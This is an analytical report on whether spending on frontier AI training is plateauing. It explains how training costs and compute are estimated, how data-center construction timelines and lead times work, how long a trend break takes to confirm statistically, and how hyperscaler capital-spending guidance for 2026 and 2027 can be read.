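# Early signs that spending on frontier AI training is leveling off

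## What a training budget is and why estimates of it come late

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. AI labs, the companies that build them, have multiplied their spending on training more or less every year for a decade. Models trained with more computing power tend to be better, so a leveling off in that spending would be a reason to expect slower progress. It would also be hard to detect, because labs rarely publish what a model cost and outside researchers can only start to estimate the cost once the model exists.

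A lab builds a frontier model in two stages. In pre-training, it feeds trillions of words through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) until the network predicts the next fragment of text well. In post-training, the lab refines the model with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks many times and the lab strengthens whatever led to success. Both stages run on accelerators, which are AI chips such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Labs connect tens of thousands of these chips. The final training run is the single large computation that produces the released model. Labs first run months of experiments and failed attempts on the same kind of chips.

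*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that, on average, 44 percent of the hardware and electricity cost of a final training run went to accelerators, 29 percent to the rest of the servers, 17 percent to the network between them and 9 percent to electricity. For four models, the paper also counted the pay of researchers and engineers over the whole of development, which came to between 29 and 49 percent of the total when company shares were included. A training budget covers only computing, so it excludes this pay.

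### Three sums under one name

People use "training budget" for very different amounts. It can mean the cost of the final training run, or of a lab's research compute for a year, which is all the computing it uses for training and experiments but not for serving customers. It can also mean the capital cost of the cluster, which is the price of buying the chips, servers and network outright, sometimes with the building.

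GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, shows how much these measures can differ. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its final training run cost $40 million. The hardware cost of all the computing in its development, including experiments, came to about $90 million, and buying the cluster cost $800 million. Someone who compared the cluster price of one model with the run cost of another could find a twentyfold jump even if spending had not changed.

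The amounts are much larger now. Most public figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute where four of the 2024 paper's six authors worked, so the figures below are less independent than the number of publications suggests. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) put the cost of the final training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, at around $500 million. It put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion.

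The OpenAI figures rest on press reports of the company's own projections, and Epoch had to assume how to spread part of the 2024 sum over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that it split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving customers. Half of a third of $50 billion gives a rough estimate of a little over $8 billion for research in 2025, close to the $9 billion figure. Much of the $50 billion will likewise pay for answering users' questions rather than research.

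The final run may be the smaller part of research compute. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a model's whole development used between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as its final run. Epoch's later work on OpenAI found a larger share going to experiments, which used more of the company's computing in 2024 than final runs and customers combined. Outsiders can estimate final runs model by model, but they cannot see the experiments, and a lab can spend less on final runs while spending more overall.

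Who pays for the hardware also varies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The capital cost of their clusters therefore appears in another company's accounts, and the labs cover it through rent. Google and Meta buy their own hardware.

### Pricing a run

A cluster outlives the run, so charging its whole price to one model would overstate the cost. Cottier and colleagues charged each run only with the value that the chips lose while it lasts, a method called amortization. They assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve on them, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth about 72 percent of its price after one year. A chip's value when the run starts is then

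start value = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip came on the market)

where the purchase price includes the chip's share of servers and network. The cost of the run, before electricity, is approximately

cost of run ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

In this formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10). A 100-day run on new chips therefore uses up about 9 percent of the cluster's purchase price, which is why that price is at least ten times the cost of the run.

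Cottier and colleagues applied the method to 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, and estimated that training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. A cruder method, multiplying chip-hours by the rental price of a chip, gave almost the same growth rate (2.5) but costs about twice as high. The growth estimate therefore depends less on the method than the dollar figures do. Extrapolating the trend, they projected a training run costing about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

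The newest cost trend comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, 2026, which reports that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, has grown 5 times a year since 2020 for frontier language models. Compute grows faster than cost because chips improve. The performance that a dollar buys has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives a little over 5, close to the growth in compute.

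An older estimate in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had costs doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. The estimates of 2.4, 2.8 and 3.5 don't show that growth accelerated, because their samples differ; the 2024 paper included older systems such as image generators and game-playing programs. Multi-year growth rates also respond slowly to a recent change. If spending grew 3.5 times a year for five years and then stayed flat for one, the six-year average would still be 2.8.

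### Slower growth and a plateau

A plateau means that yearly spending stays roughly level. As a working rule, a year's total should fall within about 20 percent of the previous year's. The cut-off is a convention, though at these growth rates a cut-off of 10 or 30 percent would sort most cases the same way. Growth that drops from 3.5 times a year to 2 times is a slowdown, and the sums still climb steeply. Suppose a lab's research compute costs $1 billion in the first year:

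| Research compute, $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 3.5 times | 1 | 3.5 | 12 | 43 |
| Growth slows to 2 times, then 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Plateau | 1 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

In the middle row, the lab adds $3.5 billion in each of the last two years, more than it added in the second year, even as its growth rate falls by more than half. The chip market has already slowed in a similar way. According to Epoch, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

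Training compute can keep growing even when spending is flat. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, a constant budget buys about 50% more computing each year.

Growth in the compute used for final training runs can also slow for reasons that have little to do with money. Epoch AI split the growth of training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.4 times a year), more chips (1.7 times) and longer runs (1.5 times). Runs cannot keep getting longer, because past some point a lab would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. It also gives a figure of 1.4 times a year for run length, and at that rate the end of the trend alone would cut compute growth from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless labs added chips faster to compensate.

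### How outsiders estimate training compute

The most direct method, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out, starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the cluster reaches in practice. Delays in memory and networking usually hold it to between 30 and 50 percent in large runs. Take 200,000 chips with a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second each (a 1 with 15 zeros, about the speed of an Nvidia H100), running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 35 percent utilization:

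200,000 × 1e15 × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6e26 FLOP

At 30 percent the estimate would be 5.2e26, and at 50 percent 8.6e26. If each chip, with its share of servers and network, cost $40,000 new, the cluster cost $8 billion and the run, under the amortization formula, cost about $700 million before electricity.

Where a lab discloses the model's size and the amount of training text, researchers can leave the hardware aside:

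training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the network uses about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six. Epoch AI prefers this count when the necessary details are available, because it doesn't require guessing hardware utilization. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's openly published model with 405 billion parameters, Epoch estimates 3.8e25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens.

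Most leading labs disclose neither set of facts, so researchers estimate training compute from test scores. They fit a curve of score against compute for models whose compute they know, then use it to estimate a closed model's compute from its scores. When Epoch checked this on models with known compute, the error averaged a factor of 2.2. The method fails for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also depend on the compute they use while doing so.

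Epoch attaches error bands to its entries. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within 31. With compute growing 5 times a year, a factor of 3 is about eight months of growth and a factor of 10 about seventeen. The error on a single "likely" estimate could therefore be large enough to mask a year-long plateau.

### The gap in the published record

All these methods need a released model, or at least a run that somebody has talked about, and the chips for that run were ordered long before. Even then the evidence can be thin. Epoch's figure for GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP, depends on secondhand reports of the hardware and the training time. Eight of the 33 models on its list of those above 1e25 FLOP have no figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch included them because of their quality and their makers' resources.

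In September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published figure for training compute was about 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4. An undated summary of Epoch's findings still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The summary must date from September 2026 or later, because it links to a tool that Epoch launched that month. Parts of it are out of date (its entry for the largest data center is well below Epoch's November figure), so the Grok 4 line may be too. But no public estimate of training compute seems to exist for any closed model of 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, the commentary page *GPT 6* gives approximate dates but no public figure for parameters, data or total training time. According to the page, training started around January, pre-training ended around July, and reinforcement learning was still under way in August, when it paused on the 14th and resumed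 on the 28th.

Missing estimates can make spending look as if it has leveled off. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, the most expensive run in Epoch's database as of July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That is growth of only 2 times a year over the three years and four months since GPT-4, far below Epoch's figure of 3.5. If the record belongs to Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, growth up to that point was about 2.7 times a year and the line has been flat since. A plateau would produce a flat line, but so would larger runs in 2026 that nobody could estimate. Counts of very large models have the same weakness, since Epoch can count only models whose compute it can estimate.

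### Why GPT-5's smaller run was not a plateau

Sometimes the estimates show a fall that is misleading. OpenAI had historically trained each whole-numbered GPT with about a hundred times the compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how this seemed to support headlines declaring that scaling was dead.

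Epoch's explanation is that the techniques behind reasoning models made extra post-training unusually productive. Until about September 2024, when this changed, most labs used a hundred times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. In Epoch's illustration, a lab that might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to match the result with $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

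OpenAI's spending on research compute rose by a factor of 1.8, from about $5 billion to about $9 billion, in the same year that its final training run got smaller. A single small run is therefore weak evidence of a plateau unless research compute also levels off at more than one lab.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 is uncertain. In its list of large models, Epoch estimates from test scores that GPT-4.5 took 6.4e25 FLOP to train. It puts Grok 4's compute about eight times higher, yet in September 2025 it guessed that GPT-4.5 had cost only slightly less than Grok 4. Epoch thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, but it bases that judgment more on reasoning about OpenAI's choices than on firm measurements of the two models.

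Epoch also forecast that post-training compute, which by one estimate was growing tenfold every four months, would soon rival pre-training compute, and that the cheap gains from scaling it would run out in little more than a year. Epoch expected labs to return to larger runs after that, and said GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra is now out, but there is still no public estimate of its training compute to check the forecast against.

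## When each stage of spending becomes visible, and how to test a signal

A public estimate of training compute comes at the end of a process that starts with a decision to spend. Investors put up money, the lab or its cloud partner draws up a plan, and a builder secures land and electricity. Someone orders chips, the chips arrive, and engineers start up the cluster. The lab then trains and releases a model, and outsiders estimate how much compute the training used. Most of these steps leave a public trace, but the traces don't always appear in the order in which the money moves.

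### A fast site and a slow one

xAI's first Colossus cluster, in Memphis, Tennessee, went up unusually fast. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images, permits and company statements, dates the start of work to April 24, 2024, when a road appeared on the site of a former Electrolux factory. News of the money came after that. Converge Digest's *xAI activates Project Colossus in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* dates xAI's $6 billion funding round to May 2024. The factory had 15 megawatts of power at first, about a tenth of what 100,000 chips would need. Builders quoted 18 to 24 months for new construction, so, according to R&D World, Musk's team turned them down and leased generators and mobile cooling.

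Epoch counts 25,000 H100-equivalents at the site on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2, by which point the capital cost had reached $5.3 billion. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common unit for mixed stocks of chips. Fortune (2024) reported the next day that the site had started up, along with Musk's claim that the build had taken 122 days. Glenn Lockwood's notes on large computing systems cite Nvidia as saying that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

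xAI needed the cluster to train Grok 3, as Epoch AI notes, and released the model in February 2025. Epoch AI's *AI models* says that its database generally picks up major models within two weeks of release. Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch's data with an estimate above 1e26 FLOP. Someone who waited for that number was about ten months behind the road and nine behind the funding round.

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took far longer. Crusoe builds it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to May 31, 2024. According to DC Byte's *Abilene Clean Campus (Stargate Site 1)*, the project became public in July 2024 as "Project Ludicrous," and President Trump announced it again in January 2025 as part of Stargate, a $500 billion program whose partners were raising an initial $100 billion. Lockwood lists $292 million for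 construction of the first building, due by May 2025, and another $140 million for interior work, due by September.

The chip order became public through the press. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* relayed a Bloomberg report that 16,000 of the chips would be in place by the end of the summer and the rest by the end of 2026. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and Crusoe (2025) said on September 30 that early training work was already running. Epoch puts the first building in full operation on about September 26. DC Byte lists the first phase as live in the first half of the year, probably because Crusoe had connected the buildings to power by then. Companies differ on what "operational" means, and at this site the definition changes the date by at least three months.

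OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had trained the model at Abilene. According to Epoch, only two of the site's eight buildings were running by then, with 255,000 H100-equivalents, so GPT-5.5 can have used at most a quarter of the roughly one million that Epoch estimates for the finished site. No outside estimate of the model's training compute followed. The closest thing to one is a guess in a forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, of 1.3e27 FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5 as well."

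| Event | Colossus: months before Grok 3 | Abilene: months before GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground work starts | 10 (April 2024) | 23 (May 2024) |
| Funding or plan becomes public | 9 (May 2024) | 21 (July 2024), then 15 (January 2025) |
| First chips on site | 6 (August 2024) | 10 (June 2025) |
| First large block runs | 5 (September 2024) | 7 (September 2025) |
| Outside estimate of training compute | shortly after release | none |

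These gaps are measured from when each event happened. Outsiders usually learned of it later, so the real warning time was shorter than the table suggests, particularly for land clearing, which looks much the same whether a builder plans a warehouse or an AI cluster. Epoch AI uses satellite images to date a site. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days, weather permitting, but sharp ones are sporadic. Epoch assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing. At Abilene, it also looked at how many cars stood next to each building and whether they were neatly parked.

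### Whether larger projects take longer

In September 2025 Epoch AI published an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho that the chain gets longer as projects grow, and that this alone will slow the growth of computing. Nobody knows what a much larger cluster will earn. Investors therefore won't pay for a thousandfold jump in one go. They will pay for a step of perhaps ten times, wait until the resulting models reach customers, and then decide on the next step. Meanwhile each step takes longer than the one before, because larger projects run into slower obstacles:

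| Investment by one lab | Main obstacle | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

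Edelman and Ho read this as roughly one extra year of lead time, the time from planning a project to deploying the model, for each tenfold increase in scale. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, they expected it around 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold increases, so one extra year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. Their estimate is five years later because the delays accumulate as the scale rises.

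They were also unsure of the size of the effect. Near the end of the piece, they say lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, although their headline figure is about a year. Their argument also covers a lab's whole stock of compute, so final training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if labs gave training a larger share.

Construction times since then fit the argument fairly well. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* covers xAI's second Memphis site, where land clearing began on February 28, 2025. The site reached about 1.1 million H100-equivalents around July 2026, sixteen months later. The first Colossus took a little over four months to reach 100,000 and not quite ten to reach 200,000. Depending on which of those stages is the baseline, a tenfold increase in computing power added between eight and eleven months. A tenfold increase in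 dollars, the measure Edelman and Ho use in their table, added about twelve to fourteen months. But this is one builder and two sites, and the first site was a converted factory. Another of Edelman and Ho's examples now fits the argument less well. They cited late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, and Epoch now projects that it will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

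The data on capacity show no matching slowdown up to mid-2026, but they are too noisy to rule out a mild one. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading AI supercomputers doubled in computing power every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The newer figure rests on only ten records. When Epoch varied the data a thousand times within their margins of error, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1.

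Growth in the labs' spending on compute seems to have sped up. Edelman and Ho based their estimate of 2.2 times a year on OpenAI's spending between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* now puts OpenAI's growth at 3 times a year and Anthropic's at 4.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that investors wait for one project to earn returns before starting the next. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI campus in Abilene moves to phase two* reports that work on six more buildings at Abilene began in March 2025, half a year before the first building was in full operation. xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 the month it released Grok 3. Builders who start the next project before the last one has earned anything can keep growth steady even when every project takes longer. They also commit more money before they know the returns, so if they changed their minds, the first sign would be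 new projects that never start.

Epoch's projections include a pause. In June it expected no site to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, with capacity returning to trend around the end of that year. If the sites due then are delayed, Edelman and Ho's forecast will look more accurate than it does now.

### How long the compute trend takes to bend

An observer could ignore construction and simply watch for training compute to fall below its trend of 5 times a year. On a flat budget it would grow only as fast as chips improve per dollar, which *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, puts at 1.4 times a year. Since single estimates are so uncertain, a common convention is to wait until the gap between the old trend and the new one reaches two standard deviations of the scatter in the estimates ("two sigma"). In orders of magnitude, where 1 means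 a factor of ten, the wait is

months = 12 × (2 × scatter) ÷ (log₁₀ of old growth − log₁₀ of new growth)

With a scatter of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two, this gives

12 × 0.6 ÷ (0.70 − 0.15) ≈ 13 months

All three inputs are assumptions. The scatter of 0.3 roughly matches Epoch AI's "confident" label, whose error bands are meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten. The "likely" label implies about twice that scatter, and Epoch marks its figure for Claude Opus 4 as less certain still. The growth rates are also disputable. The forum post found that frontier training systems grew 3.55 times a year between 2022 and 2026, well below 5. One reply argues that growth after a funding plateau would be nearer 1.56, because chip output would keep expanding.

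| Growth before | Growth after | Scatter | Months to a two-sigma gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 13 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 0.3 | 14 |
| 3.55 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 18 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 26 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.3 | 32 |

The time needed to confirm a slowdown depends heavily on the quality of the estimates and the size of the change. A slowdown to 3x growth a year would take nearly three years to confirm. If spending plateaus, the exact growth rate afterward hardly matters.

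The calculation treats the old trend as known exactly and uses one estimate at a time. Averaging four estimates from around the same date would halve the scatter and cut the wait to under seven months if their errors were independent. They probably aren't, because outsiders make similar guesses about utilization for different labs or infer compute from the same test scores. Checking models one by one also produces false alarms. Any one model has about a 2 percent chance of landing at least two standard deviations below the trend by luck, so with ten models a year, the chance that at least one does is about 20 percent.

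Estimates from real data have been at least this slow to become precise. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that the training compute of notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024 grew 4.4 times a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 11.8. So 27 months of data could barely rule out the growth rate that would result if spending stopped growing. Chip sales give better data, with a reading every quarter, and they clearly showed the slowdown after 2023. But Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, which it says are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

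The thirteen months also start only when the first affected model comes out. Suppose investors refuse to fund a larger site in January 2027. If the site would have taken as long to build as Abilene, the first affected model would come out around December 2028, and the compute estimates would confirm the change in early 2030. If it would have been built as fast as the first Colossus, confirmation would come around the end of 2028. Slower improvement in AI systems themselves would take even longer to become visible. According to a guess in another reply to the forum post, if compute growth dropped sharply by 2029, slower progress would become obvious only in 2031 or 2032.

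### Four tests for a signal

Any signal that turns before the compute estimates do is worth watching, but turning early isn't enough. Four tests apply to each signal in the following sections.

**How early the signal turns.** Lead time should be measured in months from the day a reading becomes public to the turn in training budgets, and it should be fairly constant. Ground work began 10 months before the model at one site and 23 months before it at the other, so a halt in new construction would be a sign that a slowdown was coming but not of when.

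One test of a signal is how often it raises false alarms. GPT-5's smaller final training run was a false alarm, and Epoch's record of xAI's first Colossus site contains another. In September 2025 xAI removed some of the site's chillers while adding cooling towers. Epoch's estimate of the site's computing power, which depends partly on visible cooling equipment, fell 24 percent, from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents, although xAI was only changing the cooling. By November the estimate was back to 276,000. A stricter threshold removes alarms like this but also delays the signal.

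**One test is how closely a signal tracks training rather than other computing.** Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. World chip sales could therefore fall while training budgets rise, or the reverse. A site's purpose can also change. xAI built the first Colossus to train Grok, but since May 2026 Anthropic has had the right to all of the site's computing capacity.

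**How easily the discloser can shape it.** A company has more control over its own announcements than over a satellite image. Permit filings fall in between, since they carry legal weight but give planned dates. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had passed its goal of "securing" 10 gigawatts, a word that may cover sites nobody has built yet. Days earlier, Oracle had said that 200 megawatts were operating at Abilene. Companies can also shape what reporters see. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) describes a press tour of the half-built Abilene site on September 23, 2025, where company chiefs and Senator Ted Cruz met reporters and the executives answered critics of Stargate's progress. The halls full of chips were real, but by Epoch's dating the first of the eight buildings was only just reaching full operation that week.

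### Dating a turn when there have been few

Judging whether a signal came early or was a false alarm requires a date for the turn itself. Economists have the most practice at dating turns. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organization, uses several monthly series, including employment, income and industrial production, to pick the month in which overall activity peaked. It waits until the evidence is clear, so it did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. Researchers who prefer a mechanical rule often use one that Gerhard Bry and Charlotte Boschan published in 1971. It marks a month as a peak if the series is higher than in the five months on either side, and it discards cycles that are too short. An indicator counts as leading if it turns before such dates over many cycles and rarely turns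 at other times.

Slowing growth is harder to date than an outright fall because economists must first estimate the trend, and the most recent part of that estimate shifts as new data arrive. The 20 percent rule for a plateau in training budgets doesn't require estimating a trend, but nobody can apply it until a second full year of spending is over.

The larger difficulty is the small number of past cases. The United States has had twelve recessions since the Second World War, and indicators chosen on that record still fail. The index of leading indicators published by the Conference Board, a business research group, fell through 2022 and 2023, but the recession the group forecast didn't come. Spending on frontier training has never plateaued, so any test of a signal has to use slowdowns in related industries.

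Suppose a signal turned early in three out of three such slowdowns. A signal that turns early only 37 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of doing that. With five worthless signals, each as likely to turn late as early, there is about an even chance that at least one will have a perfect record over the three. Choosing afterward which slowdowns count raises that chance. A perfect record over three cases is therefore weaker evidence than a physical reason for the signal to come first, such as the half year or so that a large order of chips takes to arrive.

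## Capital spending guidance from the largest cloud companies

Most frontier labs either rent computing hardware from large technology companies or belong to them, so decisions to spend less on training hardware should affect the budgets of a few hyperscalers. These are the largest cloud and internet companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. They publish forecasts of their spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers, called capital expenditure (capex) guidance, before they spend most of the money.

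### How companies set and revise the forecast

Each company reports its results a few weeks after a quarter ends and usually gives its capital spending forecast on the earnings call that follows. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast a total for the calendar year in late January or early February, then confirm or change it in April, July and October. In October they tend to describe the following year's spending without giving a figure.

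The January figure therefore covers about the next eleven months. The time from first chips to model was six months at Colossus and ten at Abilene. At that pace, a January 2027 forecast of flat spending for the year would apply to chips for models due between mid-2027 and late 2028.

Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so the results it reported in October 2026 were for the first quarter of fiscal 2027. It forecasts the next quarter in dollars and has recently added a figure for the calendar year. Press reports sometimes confuse fiscal and calendar years. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* gave Microsoft's $170 billion forecast as covering the year to June 2027, although the company had given it for calendar 2026. The mistake matters because spending is growing so fast. At 70 percent annual growth, a twelve-month total starting six months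 later would be about 30 percent higher with no change in plans.

The totals cover chips and servers, buildings, and some leases. From July to September 2026, roughly three-quarters of Microsoft's capital spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors. About 65 percent of Alphabet's technical infrastructure spending went to servers and networking, and 35 percent went to data centers. Amazon's forecast covers the whole company, and Amazon listed robotics and satellites among the reasons for the forecast.

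Leases make capex guidance especially hard to interpret. Accountants classify a lease as a finance lease, and treat it much like a purchase, if it meets any of several tests, such as covering most of the asset's useful life. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease as capex on the day the lease begins. An operating lease, which is closer to ordinary rent, never enters capex. In July Microsoft (2026) told analysts that it would now assume its data centers last 25 years instead of 15. More of its future leases would then count as operating leases, so its capex forecast for 2026 fell to $175 billion. It had been $190 billion, as CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* noted. Microsoft's plans were otherwise unchanged, so the 8 percent drop reflected the accounting change rather than a cut in planned investment.

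Meta uses a different arrangement to keep some construction out of its capex. It owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Other investors are therefore covering up to $33 billion of construction for Meta's use for now.

Higher component prices inflate the spending totals. Amazon raised its 2026 forecast by $20 billion in July because memory chips had become more expensive. According to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*, the company still planned to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027, as it had before. Microsoft's April forecast included about $25 billion to cover higher component prices, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Together, these price increases account for about $45 billion, or about 6 percent of what the four companies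 plan to spend in 2026, and add no computing capacity.

### Reading the growth rate

Charles Fitzgerald, an investor who tallies hyperscaler spending on his blog Platformonomics, collected the forecasts for 2026 in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The table uses his figures, in billions of dollars.

| | January | July | October | Spent July–September | On 2027, in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 | "meaningfully more" spending |
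| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 | capex to "increase significantly" |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 | its Muse models to run over 10 times more cost-efficiently within a year |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 | spending to accelerate from January to June |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 | about 210 | |

Business Standard's editorial *AI capex boom* (2026) gives a slightly lower third-quarter total of $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. By either total, spending rose more than 80 percent in a year.

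Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027. That would be another record, but it would also be a sharp slowdown. He notes that their third-quarter spending came to 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024, which puts 2024 at about $250 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts hyperscalers' capex growth in 2025 at about 70 percent. From those two figures:

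| | Spending, $ billion | Increase, $ billion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250 | | |
| 2025 | 425 | 175 | 70% |
| 2026 (October forecasts) | 730 | 305 | 72% |
| 2027 (Fitzgerald's expectation) | 1,000 | 270 | 37% |

If spending reached $1 trillion in 2027, the growth rate would halve and the dollar increase would be smaller than in 2026. Spending would have to reach about $1.24 trillion to keep growing at 70 percent. Under the 20 percent rule, anything below about $880 billion would count as a plateau. "Meaningfully more" and "increase significantly" are compatible with both slower growth and an unchanged rate, so the October calls give little indication of which to expect in 2027. The January figures will be much more informative about 2027 spending.

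The 2026 forecasts also imply that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft will together spend between $164 billion and $184 billion in the fourth quarter, 25 to 40 percent more than in the third. Amazon's forecast implies a drop. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon had spent about $180 billion by September, including $79 billion in the third quarter, which leaves only $40 billion for the fourth. Either Amazon will exceed its forecast, or Fitzgerald's count includes leases, which the forecast leaves out because it covers only cash spending.

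### Microsoft's shortfall in October 2026

In July Microsoft said it would spend over $50 billion in the quarter to September, but it spent $45.2 billion. It also cut its forecast for the calendar year from $175 billion to $170 billion. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief financial officer Amy Hood attributed this to third parties delivering capacity late. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports that the delays involved "GPU-as-a-service" contracts, under which Microsoft rents computing on chips run by outside companies. A finance lease counts in full as capex on the day it begins, so a delay from September to January could move the whole sum into the next year.

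Microsoft's capex rose 30 percent from a year earlier, after a rise of more than 70 percent in the quarter before, but a drop in finance leases held down the growth rate. Leases fell from $11.1 billion, according to Converge Digest, to $7.4 billion. Without them, spending rose 59 percent, from $23.8 billion to $37.8 billion. The change in the assumed life of buildings probably explains part of the drop in leases, and it also removed $15 billion from the full-year figure. SiliconANGLE's report implies that Microsoft spent about $118 billion in 2025, so $170 billion would be growth of 44 percent, or 57 percent with the $15 billion added back.

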